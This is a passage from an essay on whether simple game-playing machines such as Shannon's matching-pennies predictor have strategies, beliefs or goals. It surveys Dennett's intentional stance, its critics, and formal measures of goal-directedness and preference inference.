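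Lacan's commentators have drawn more definite theories from his seminar. Liu finds in it a "cybernetic unconscious", a system of symbols governed by the laws of probability, and thinks that Lacan closely followed Guilbaud's criticism of Poe. Courtois and Tazdaït stress that Lacan departed from Guilbaud. They read the back-and-forth reasoning, which Lacan later called an "indefinite oscillation", as an argument from common knowledge that the game has no solution in which each player makes a definite choice. They also note that he never used mixed strategies, and the session supports this, since he discussed random play without recommending it as the answer. But the term "common knowledge" in this sense dates from the late 1960s, and the precise theorem is Courtois and Tazdaït's.

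### Following moves and modelling thoughts

Shannon placed his machine nearer to Poe's way of playing than to von Neumann's, and he described Poe's approach as psychological in the passage that LiteratePrograms quotes. The machine resembles Poe's schoolboy in its aim, because both try to exploit an opponent instead of settling for an even score. Lacan's remark that the machine can't put itself in a person's place concerns its method, so it doesn't contradict Shannon's comparison. Shannon wrote, in a passage that Boing Boing reprints, that the machine searches for patterns "in the behavior of its human opponent". It keeps no record of what the opponent believes, expects or intends.

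Shannon used a view about minds to choose the eight situations. He distinguished wins from losses because people react to them, and somebody who has just lost may want to try something else. A defender might credit the machine with this view, but the machine only sorts results with relays, and would sort them in the same way if a clockwork toy replaced the person.

A record of play may not show whether a player is following moves or modelling thoughts. If the schoolboy knew only the past choices and always drew the same conclusions from them, a lookup table could reproduce all his guesses. To see the difference, we have to give both players information that isn't in the history. Suppose that halfway through a game, someone falsely tells the opponent that the machine has jammed and will play heads from now on. The opponent wins when the choices differ, so he will play tails. A player who overhears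 the lie and thinks about what the opponent believes can play tails in the next round. Shannon's machine predicts the new behaviour in a given situation only after seeing it there twice.

Modelling an opponent's thoughts is an advantage, but having a strategy can't require it, because some opponents have no thoughts. A woman who knows the design of Shannon's machine can beat it by keeping its records herself with a pencil. She clearly has a strategy, even though her opponent has no mind. If a screen hid whether she was playing the machine or a clerk following its rules, she would keep the same records and make the same choices. A player who makes her choices by tossing a coin doesn't even need to know how her opponent chooses.

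The original argument was that an opponent, unlike the weather, responds to what we do. This is true, and a player who ignores it can lose, as Shannon's machine does against the woman with the pencil. But a player who overlooks something important about the game still has a strategy, although it has a weakness. The schoolboy would be in the same position against an opponent who reasoned one step further than he did.

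Some kinds of strategy do require more than a record of the opponent's moves. Shannon's machine has a method only for the first half of Guilbaud's ruse, guessing what the other player will do. Its random moves hide its next choice, but it makes them when it has no prediction to act on, not because the opponent has begun to predict it. SEER comes a little closer, since it returns to equal odds in a state of play after losing there twice, but it is responding to its losses and has no record of what the opponent expects.

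To mislead an opponent on purpose, a player must track what the opponent predicts and lead it to predict wrongly. The woman with the pencil does this whenever she completes a pattern in the machine's records in order to break it. The machine's resulting prediction consists of two entries held in relays, so deception doesn't require an opponent with a mind. The deceiving player must still represent the opponent's predictions as well as its moves, which none of the six machines does.

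## Treating the machine as if it believed and wanted things

A visitor who keeps losing to the predictor might say, "It wants to win, and it expects me to switch after a loss." This remark may help her choose her next move even though she has never seen the circuit. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote about such remarks for more than twenty years, proposed judging them by how well they help people predict what the machine will do, without first settling what goes on inside it.

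### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He described three ways to do this, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, we predict what the computer will do using the state of its parts and the laws of nature. The calculation for a whole chess move would be hopelessly long, so people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, such as when a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, we ignore what the parts are made of and assume that each does its job. Anyone who has the program can work out the computer's reply by following its instructions. From the intentional stance, we also assume that the design is good. We credit the computer with goals, such as checkmate, and with information about the position, and then work out the most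 reasonable move. Dennett was willing to call the goals desires and the information beliefs. He thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in any other way.

The best stance depends on what we want to do. Dennett matched the intentional stance to the computer's opponent, the design stance to someone redesigning the computer, and the physical stance to the repairman. All three work on Shannon's machine too. The visitor thinks about what the machine expects, an engineer reads the next move off the eight records, and a repairman who sees a dirty contact predicts that a relay will fail.

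Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the intentional stance as a method. Someone using it treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. On this method, the predictor ought to know that the visitor usually switches after losing, because it has received all her choices, and it ought to want to match her. So after she loses, she can expect it to play the opposite of her last choice, and she should repeat that choice.

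Dennett called something an intentional system if we can predict its behaviour reliably, and in many cases, by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He held that being a true believer is simply being a system of this kind.

We can describe anything as a rational agent if we choose its beliefs and desires to fit what it does, so the test would be useless if such a description were enough to pass it. A lectern stays where it is, just as a rational agent would if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put, and this description doesn't let us predict anything more.

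The stuck lever fails for the same reason. If we say it is convinced that its opponent is about to play heads, we predict every move correctly, but only because we already know that the lever is stuck. Against a visitor who always plays tails, Dennett's method, properly applied, gets the lever wrong, because an agent that wanted to match would soon play tails as well. Similarly, the copier keeps losing to a visitor who strictly alternates, whereas a rational agent would stop expecting her to repeat her last move. No set of beliefs and desires predicts how the coin will land. But if a woman tosses a coin because she fears that her opponent can read her, we can predict from her beliefs and desires that she will toss it again.

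### What the description is worth to a player

Dennett (1991) says in *Real Patterns* that the intentional stance is very useful in chess, where it usually rules out nine legal moves in ten. In matching pennies, ideally rational players would choose heads or tails with equal odds, so knowing that they were rational wouldn't help anyone predict a move. To predict the machine's move from the intentional stance, the visitor has to credit it with a particular expectation about her.

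Suppose that after a loss a player switches her choice seven times in ten, whatever else has happened, and that the machine's records are full. The record for the present situation then shows two switches in 49 per cent of cases, two repeats in 9 per cent, and one of each in 42 per cent. When it shows one of each, the machine guesses, so overall it plays the opposite of her last choice 70 per cent of the time (49 plus half of 42). If she realises this and repeats her choice after a loss, she wins 70 per cent of these rounds, compared with 42 per cent under her old habit.

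The advantage doesn't last, because her repeat goes into the record. If she repeats again the next time that situation arises, she has only a 35 per cent chance of winning, and the time after that she is certain to lose. We can describe this in mental terms too, by saying that the machine has caught on and now expects her to repeat. But she couldn't predict how soon that would happen just by treating the machine as a rational agent. Someone who had seen her switch dozens of times would hardly expect her to repeat after two exceptions.

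### When the observer knows the circuit

An engineer who can see the eight records can predict every move that the machine doesn't make at random, without talking about expectations. She can only guess the random moves, and nobody could do better. In the rounds after the visitor's losses, she is certain of 58 per cent of the moves and guesses half of the rest correctly, so she is right 79 per cent of the time. It would be strange if whether the machine had beliefs depended on whether the visitor or the engineer was describing it.

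In 1971 Dennett seemed to accept this consequence. He wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. In *True Believers* he rejected the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one, and admitted that he had sometimes invited that reading. He now said that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Even if the engineer ignores the visitor's remark about what the machine expects, the remark would still have correctly predicted the machine's move 70 per cent of the time.

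The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett's view by imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict human behaviour from the motions of particles. They would see us as engineers see thermostats, so perhaps from their point of view we would have no beliefs. Dennett replied that these Martians might foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, made by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

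The engineer could miss a pattern of this kind if a screen hid her opponent, which might be Shannon's machine, SEER or a clerk with a notebook. The eight records wouldn't tell her what SEER would do, but "it will come to expect a switch" would help her predict all three. However, this pattern is in a class of players, and she isn't missing anything about the one machine whose records she has. Dennett's reply is therefore less convincing for the predictor than for the stockbroker.

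In *Real Patterns*, Dennett defined more exactly what makes a pattern real. He printed the same row of black bars in six frames of 900 dots each, with different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a message such as "ten black, ten white and so on, with these exceptions" takes fewer bits, the frame contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

Two people can find different patterns in the same dots. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated pattern that takes more work but gives fewer errors. Both can make money betting on the next dot, and there may be no reason to call either of them wrong.

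If Jones and Brown bet on the predictor's moves after the visitor's losses, Jones could rely on her remark and Brown on the records:

| Basis for the bet | Moves predicted correctly | Bits needed to send 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1,000 |
| "It expects her to switch" | 70% | about 880 |
| The eight records | 79% | about 420 |

The last column assumes that the receiver knows the visitor's choices and the method of prediction, so the sender has to send only what the method does not determine, in the shortest possible code. Both descriptions are shorter than the plain list of moves, so both capture a real pattern by Dennett's definition. The next section describes numerical tests that other researchers have built on such comparisons.

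The definition is easy to satisfy. "Always heads" is much shorter than a list of a thousand heads, so the stuck lever also shows a real pattern. Adding that the lever believes heads will win makes the description longer and no more accurate. But Dennett compares a description with the plain list of data, not with the best alternative description, so we can't use the definition alone to decide when to describe beliefs rather than mechanisms.

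An earlier idea of Dennett's explains why the engineer may be unimpressed by the visitor's remark. He wrote that anyone who describes part of a system as a message or a command takes out a "loan of intelligence", because something must understand the message. The theorist has to repay the loan by explaining how a mechanism does that job. For the predictor the explanation is short, since expecting a switch amounts to having "different" in both entries of a record. Dennett didn't think that such an explanation showed the original description was a mistake. He recommended describing systems this way as the most promising way to discover how they work.

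### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a machine as simple as a thermostat can have beliefs. He said that it can believe the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and that its goal is for the room to be all right. In his account it has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heating is on. McCarthy admitted that we can understand thermostats perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he made the claim partly to provoke.

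McCarthy's serious argument concerned programs whose complete text we have. Even then, we usually can't observe the program's present state, and the easiest way to express what we know about it may be to say what the program believes. A full simulation might also be far too slow. And a repairer can reason from a false belief to the fault that caused it. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; a valve was stuck. Someone repairing the predictor could likewise ask whether it had a false belief about the visitor's choices or whether the relay that displayed its moves had jammed.

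McCarthy wanted a rule that would say, for every state of a machine, which sentences the machine believes in that state. He judged such a rule as a whole. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and should change in response to observations. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and we should ascribe no more beliefs than we need. The following rule does well by these criteria if the predictor's goal is that the two choices should agree:

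| Record for a situation | What the predictor believes |
|---|---|
| same, same | The opponent will repeat in this situation |
| different, different | The opponent will switch in this situation |
| anything else | nothing about this situation |

The rule reduces the 65,536 possible states of eight full records to 6,561 combinations of beliefs, because it treats "same, different" and "different, same" alike. Both records lead to a random move, but they lead to different beliefs later. If the opponent switches once more, "same, different" becomes "different, different" and the machine starts to expect a switch, while "different, same" becomes "same, different" and it still expects nothing. The beliefs alone don't explain this difference, and McCarthy thought that descriptions of people's minds always have gaps like this.

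Under the requirement of economy, a stone has no beliefs because it neither changes nor acts. The stuck lever has none for the same reason, and the coin has none because no belief would explain how it falls. The copier does have beliefs. It expects heads or tails, depending on what it last observed, and acts on that expectation.

In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's paper was published, McCarthy also criticised Dennett for requiring "unnecessarily complete" structures of belief and desire, perhaps to persuade behaviourists. He compared this to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful. In his view, the thermostat belongs at 1 or 2. He also doubted that ascribing beliefs to something always requires ascribing goals to it. If he was right, we could say that the predictor expects a switch without saying that it wants to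 win.

Dennett accepted, half-jokingly, that a thermostat has beliefs, but he pointed out that it has no concept of heat. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different parts, so at most it believes that something is too high or too low. The predictor's expectations are almost as vague. If we connected its input to a rain gauge that registered each day as wet or dry, it would look for the same patterns in the weather, and its relays would work the same way.

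Dennett thought a system's beliefs become more definite as it gains ways to observe its surroundings and act on them. He imagined a heating controller that could see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and shop around for fuel. We couldn't simply transfer that controller to a water tank. On this view, no sharp line separates the thermostat from a person, but the predictor is much closer to the thermostat.

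### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett largely agreed with Dennett but wanted a stricter rule. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he proposed that we may describe a thing's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. He called this the unity condition.

Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we have no reason to say that the creature wants food and thinks it can get some. Other animals look for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. The occasions are alike in that the animal could do something to get food, and its movements are alike in that they tend to get it. To allow for mistakes, Bennett requires only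 that an occasion resemble ones on which food was available. Saying that the animal wants food and thinks it can get some also lets us make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which we couldn't get from a list of separate reactions.

The stuck lever clearly fails the test, since it makes a single movement and doesn't respond to anything. The copier fails for the same reason as the thermostat. Its two reactions, heads after heads and tails after tails, cover everything it does, so saying that it wants to win and thinks people repeat themselves doesn't tie together any more of its behavior.

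The predictor is a harder case. What it has learned can reverse its prediction for the same situation, so a fixed reaction to the last two rounds can't explain its play. The machine may play heads because its opponent tends to repeat after wins, or because she tends to switch after losses. On both occasions, heads will win if she behaves as she has before, and this common feature looks like the kind of unity Bennett had in mind.

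But a single mechanical rule unites the same episodes. If the two entries for the present situation agree, the predictor plays the choice they indicate. It also has only one way of choosing between two moves, so without its records it could only guess, whereas a hungry animal that couldn't smell its prey might still find it by sight. The predictor therefore gets further than the copier but still fails. This verdict doesn't depend on the observer, because the rule covers the predictor's moves whether or not the visitor knows the rule.

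McCarthy would look for unity across different systems. He noted that thermostats' beliefs vary less than their ways of measuring temperature. Similarly, "it expects a switch" can describe Shannon's machine, SEER and the clerk, which have no mechanism in common. That is a good reason to keep the description for players in general, but it doesn't show that we need it for the predictor. Bennett's condition is more relevant to whether this particular machine has expectations.

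### Players who are less than rational

Dennett's method predicts what a thing ought to do, but people often do something else. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), which discusses Dennett's work up to the early 1980s, gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives Stich two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. An ideally rational system would never get a sum wrong, so if only such systems had beliefs, we couldn't explain the boy's mistake in this ordinary way.

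The objection is especially relevant to matching pennies. In 1971 Dennett described game theory as another theory of rational agents, whose predictions work for people because evolution has designed people well as players. For this game, the theory predicts play without any pattern. SEER's reported record against people is strong evidence that they didn't play that way, so a theory that leaves out mistakes can't explain the machine's success.

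Stich found two possible answers in Dennett's writings. The "hard line" keeps to ideal rationality and uses the design stance to explain lapses. Stich objected that we explain familiar mistakes in terms of beliefs all the time, and stop only when someone's errors are bizarre. The "soft line" starts from an ideal agent and adds particular defects, such as a poor memory. Stich preferred the soft line, and in *True Believers* Dennett said that we begin with perfect rationality and revise it downward as necessary. But in a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett worried that building a fixed amount of error into a theory of belief would be like adding a rule to chess that permitted a certain number of illegal moves.

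To make the mental description of the predictor accurate, we can say that the predictor forgets everything except the last two occasions in each situation, takes two matching occasions as conclusive, and never applies what it has learned in one situation to another. This description predicts every move that isn't random, but it has also become a description of the circuit. Dennett said that anyone who keeps correcting for imperfections eventually ends up at the design stance. With a person, we can stop long before that and still have a description far shorter than any account of the brain. The predictor is so simple that an accurate mental description of it is no shorter than a description of its circuit.

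Stich compares others with us instead of with an ideal. On his view, when we say that someone believes something, we mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would make us assert it. Such a state can cause behaviour, and its similarity to ours depends partly on what else a person in that state would infer. The predictor's record causes its moves, but very little else follows from it. Someone who expected the visitor to switch after a loss might also infer that she was impatient, or that other people would switch too. By Stich's standard, "it expects a switch" therefore fits the predictor badly, while the boy at the lemonade stand still has beliefs because we make the same kinds of mistake.

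### Searle's charge that it is only "as if"

The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy was wrong to ascribe beliefs to thermostats at all. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle called the idea his favourite of the exaggerated claims made for the digital computer. He recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed the three beliefs.

Searle objected that such a machine only behaves as if it had beliefs, whereas people really have them. Dennett gave a good example of "as if" talk himself. An electrician told him that lightning wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, so the owner of a water pump can protect it by giving the lightning a more obvious path. The advice is sound, though nobody thinks that lightning wants anything. On Searle's view, the visitor's remark about the predictor may be just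 as useful, and just as false if she means it literally.

Dennett declined to separate the real believers from the things we merely treat as believers, because he thought the task would either never end or end only by an arbitrary decision. He found it interesting that the method works at all, even in the worst cases. In 1971 he had argued that it makes no difference to our predictions whether we call the computer's states beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots". The philosophy course page *The Intentional Stance* takes him to mean that talk about the beliefs of people, as well as machines, is useful without being literally true.

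Dennett was further from Searle about machines, and less sceptical about people, than this makes him sound. In *Real Patterns* he compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find an object's centre of gravity by taking the object apart, but physicists use it in calculations and can be wrong about where it is. Dennett called his view a mild realism, in which beliefs are as real as centres of gravity.

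His reply shows that Searle's distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the next move, but it leaves open whether the predictor differs from a person. A remark of McCarthy's is more helpful on that question. He held that we may ascribe a belief to a machine when this gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. If we hear that a person expects the visitor to switch after a loss, we learn that he would probably say so if asked, would bet on it and would be surprised if she repeated her choice, whereas hearing the same about the predictor tells us only how it is likely to move.

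## Formal tests of the goal-seeking description

An observer can compare the descriptions "it wants to win" and "it always plays heads" by how probable each makes the machine's actual record of play. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's choice of stance into a calculation of this kind. The calculation gives the probability that a system is an agent, based only on the observer's stated starting assumptions and the system's inputs and outputs.

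### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues describe a device by a rule that leads straight from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The same system can have both descriptions. The comparison has three steps:

1. List the possible device rules and give each a weight. Each rule gives the observed outputs some probability, and D is the weighted average of these probabilities.
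2. List the possible goals and give each a weight. For each goal, work out the best action at every step, and suppose that an agent takes it with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. The weighted average for the goals is A.
3. Treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in the light of evidence, then puts the probability that the system is an agent at A / (A + D).

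The averaging prevents a family of descriptions from scoring highest just because it is flexible. A long list of rules nearly always contains one that fits the record, but that rule has only a small share of the weight in the average.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". One part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Describing this part mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. By the same reasoning, a table of ready answers could count as an agent if a short goal predicted its millions of entries.

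### Six journeys through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent family has four goals, one for each balloon. Their device family reacts to the triangle's last move and to what is in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion fixed rules, and the family also allows for random deviations. They report logarithms, which give roughly these odds:

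| What the triangle does | Favoured description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | device | over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
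| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The long detour still looks like the work of an agent because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. The result for the change of target depends on which agents the test includes, and Orseau and colleagues had to add some that occasionally switch goals. If every agent had to keep one goal throughout, the odds would favor the device family by about a trillion to one.

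The right description of the random journey, "every move is equally likely", isn't on either list as a separate hypothesis. It gives those 100 moves a probability about 20 times as high as the device family does. So the odds of 12 to 1 mean only that the device family predicted the moves less badly than the agent family did.

### Eighteen wins in twenty rounds

Suppose that a machine playing matching pennies makes the winning move in each round with probability 0.9 under an agent hypothesis and 0.5 under a chance hypothesis. If it wins 18 rounds out of 20, the probability of that particular sequence of wins and losses is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015, under the agent hypothesis, and 0.5²⁰, or about 0.00000095, under the chance hypothesis. The sequence is therefore about 1,570 times as probable under the agent hypothesis. An observer who began with even odds should be almost certain of the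 agent hypothesis after seeing this record, but one who began by giving it one chance in 10,000 should still give it only about 14 per cent.

If the stuck lever plays someone who always plays heads, it wins 20 rounds out of 20. The probability of this record is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, under the agent hypothesis, and 1 under the hypothesis that the lever always plays heads. The record therefore favors the second hypothesis by about 8 to 1.

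Those odds are a little unfair to the agent, because they allow it mistakes and allow the lever none. Orseau and colleagues avoid choosing an error rate by averaging over all rates from zero to one. In a game with two moves, if one move is best in each round, a particular sequence with k best moves in n rounds then has probability

1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of n. For 18 wins in 20 this is 1/3,990, which beats chance by about 263 to 1. The odds are lower than 1,570 to 1 because nobody named the right error rate in advance. For 20 wins in 20 it is 1/21. But "it plays heads with some fixed, unknown probability" also gives 20 heads a probability of 1/21. Against this opponent, playing heads and winning are the same event, so the two hypotheses remain tied however long the game lasts.

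The observer therefore has to watch the machine against several opponents, chosen so that the competing descriptions predict different moves. An opponent who always plays tails is enough to show that the lever is not seeking to win, because it loses every round. If the copier plays 20 rounds against this opponent and 20 against one who always plays heads, starting afresh each time, it wins 39 of the 40. That result favours the 90-per-cent agent over chance by 1.8 billion to one and rules out "always heads". However, the rule "it plays whatever its opponent last played" predicts all 40 moves and beats the agent hypothesis by about 600 to 1. The copier also loses to an opponent who strictly alternates, which decides the question against the agent hypothesis. Shannon's machine would do well against all three opponents, though not against the woman with the pencil.

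The 90-per-cent hypothesis also assumes that the machine can nearly always tell what its opponent is about to do. A fairer hypothesis would be that the machine makes the best move given what it has observed. Against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin, neither move is better, so this hypothesis makes the same predictions as chance, and the game provides no evidence for one over the other.

### A score for goal-directedness

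In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. For each level of success a player could achieve, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. The score comes from the one that best predicts what the system does.

Their example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right and moves toward it with probability p. If p is at least one half, its score is

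ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A mouse that moves at random scores zero, one that moves toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always moves toward it scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and they mention that a minus sign could distinguish the mouse that runs away from the one that seeks the cheese.

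Because the comparison is with chance, the stuck lever gets the highest possible score against someone who always plays heads. If the opponent is equally likely to always play heads or always play tails, the lever's score falls to zero, while the copier scores 0.69 for every round after the first. So the usefulness of this measure also depends on the choice of opponents.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. In a maze without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese scores zero, the same as a mouse wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, and they count this as an advantage. The score makes sense as a measure of what the goal helps us predict, but a mouse that scores zero may still be looking for cheese.

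A harder problem arises when a second mouse wants the same cheese. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation either becomes unmanageable or needs further assumptions about how the two reason. This is the usual situation in matching pennies. The opponents in the worked example had fixed habits, so the winning move was clear, but a person studying the machine has no such habit.

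### Reading beliefs from internal states

Another approach is to ask whether we can consistently interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs, as Biehl and Virgo (2022) do in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which a player collects rewards over time without seeing the full state of the world.

Biehl and Virgo take a Moore machine, whose changes of state may be random, and add an imagined world with a model of how it changes and what inputs it sends. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states of that world. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's belief is what Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input. The machine counts as solving a decision problem in that world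 if the interpretation is consistent and the machine's output in every state is the best action, given the belief and the problem's rewards. Biehl and Virgo prove that such a machine's beliefs change exactly as the standard solution of the problem requires, after any input the model allows.

The copier can be read this way. Suppose the imagined opponent repeats its last choice with probability 0.7, and the copier is rewarded for matching. The copier's state H then represents the belief that heads is 70 per cent likely, and state T represents the same belief about tails. An input of heads always leads to H and an input of tails to T, as Bayes' rule requires, and the copier plays the better move in both states. Any probability above one half and below one would also work.

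Against someone who strictly alternates, these beliefs are false and the copier keeps losing. The interpretation is still consistent, because Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to fit together but not to be true of the machine's surroundings. The stuck lever also passes if its single state stands for the belief that every choice has a 60 per cent chance of being heads, regardless of earlier choices.

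The predictor fits Biehl and Virgo's definition less well. If we turn the beliefs it has by McCarthy's criteria into probabilities, with even odds where it has no belief, it always plays a move that is best for the present round. But the definition also counts future rewards, and Shannon's machine doesn't take into account that its own move helps decide which of the eight situations comes next, as a player who planned ahead would. The definition also allows only one action for each belief, whereas the predictor may play either side when the odds are even.

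If we relax both requirements, the table passes too. We assign each history in the table the belief the predictor would have at that point. The definition permits this because many internal states may share a belief. So even a test of the machines' internal states can give the same result for the predictor and the table.

### A goal for every behaviour

The main difficulty for all these methods is that some goal fits almost anything a system does. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system only by the probability of each output after every possible history. They imagine an environment that responds to the system and may register a "success" at any step, whether or not the system notices. The system is optimal for that environment if no other behaviour has a better chance of at least one success.

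One of their theorems shows that if a behaviour is optimal at the start, then after any possible run of moves and inputs, the rest of it is optimal for an updated environment. This update, which describes how the beliefs in such a reading change, follows Bayes' rule but assumes that success has not yet occurred.

Suppose a machine receives no information during a game, and its goal is to win at least one round. Nine opponents in ten always play heads, and the tenth always plays tails. The machine plays heads first. In round 2 the opponent is still 90 per cent likely to play heads, but in that case the machine has already won and its next move doesn't matter. It should therefore act as if it had lost and play tails, which guarantees that it wins one of the two rounds.

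Another theorem states that a behaviour is the only optimal one for some environment exactly when it involves no chance. One direction of the proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. The jammed lever passes this test, since its goal could be never to play tails, and so does the table. The coin fails because some fixed list of moves would always serve the same goal equally well. Shannon's predictor fails for the same reason, since it sometimes moves at random.

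Limits on memory can change this result, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo show in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) using a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form of the puzzle, a driver wants to take the second of two exits that look the same, but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns off, he passes both. If he turns off with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half, so the only optimal driver without memory is one who tosses a fair coin at each exit.

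McGregor and colleagues present the theorem about fixed behaviours as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, since it means that no special kind of behaviour distinguishes optimal agents. The challenge is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem guarantees that a goal exists but not that the goal is simpler than the behaviour. The goal "It must do exactly what it does" takes as long to spell out as the device rule, so a method that penalises length gives it no advantage.

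### Does simplicity pick out the right goal?

A charge for length still may not single out the goal we would naturally name. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. They show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour if we may choose the planner freely. For the predictor, the possibilities include:

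- It wants to win and plays the move that it expects to win.
- It wants to lose and always picks the move that it expects to serve this aim worst.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring short descriptions doesn't help identify an agent's goals. In any reasonable programming language, reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to a description's length, and the least informative descriptions are among the shortest. They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a sensible agent, and that we can't get these from observation alone.

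Biehl and Virgo's requirement that the machine play optimally rules out a planner that works against its own reward, but it still allows a reading in which the copier wants to lose and believes that its opponent usually switches, because copying is then also its best move. To exclude this reading, we could require the machine's beliefs to be mostly true of the opponents it meets. Against people who tend to repeat their moves, that leaves the reading in which the copier wants to win, but against people who tend to switch, it would favour the reading in which the copier wants to lose.

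The other proposals deal with the excess of goals in different ways. Orseau and colleagues considered only four goals in their grid, but for the general case they suggest giving less weight to descriptions that need longer programs. They warn that if device descriptions are penalized for computing time and agent descriptions are not penalized for planning, everything may look like an agent, and they suggest a larger penalty on goals to compensate. McGregor and colleagues regard it as a strength that many readings fit, but admit they can't yet say which are better or more natural. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system meaningfully has a goal nearly always depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

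Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, ask how trivial each reading is rather than trying to rule out the trivial ones. They call a system a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay forever within a set of acceptable states. They prove that a system is a good regulator exactly when we can read it as holding consistent beliefs about its environment, according to which its goal is always met. These beliefs are lists of what may be the case, without probabilities.

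The theorem applies even to a doorstop, whose one belief is that the door is and will remain in an acceptable state. The lever is like the doorstop when its visitor always plays heads, since it can "believe" in every round that she will play heads again. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues rule out suspects. They haven't yet developed a measure of this difference, and they hold that the observer still chooses the system's boundary and goal.

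Some limits on the beliefs do not depend on those choices. The lever has only one state, so no interpretation can give it a belief that changes. Any belief we assign to the tape in round 50 must be the same for every opponent. Only the copier, the predictor and the table can hold different beliefs about different opponents.

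## Behaviour that fits a strategy and behaviour produced by one

Several descriptions can often fit the same machine's moves but differ on what produces them. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, illustrated the difference between fitting and guiding with a story about two Danish schools. Two sets of grammatical rules for English, one based on Latin grammar and one modern, allow exactly the same sentences. The boys at one school learn English from the old rules and the boys at the other learn it from the modern ones, and they all end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules fit what every boy says, but each set guides only the boys who learned it, since guiding "is a matter of cause and effect".

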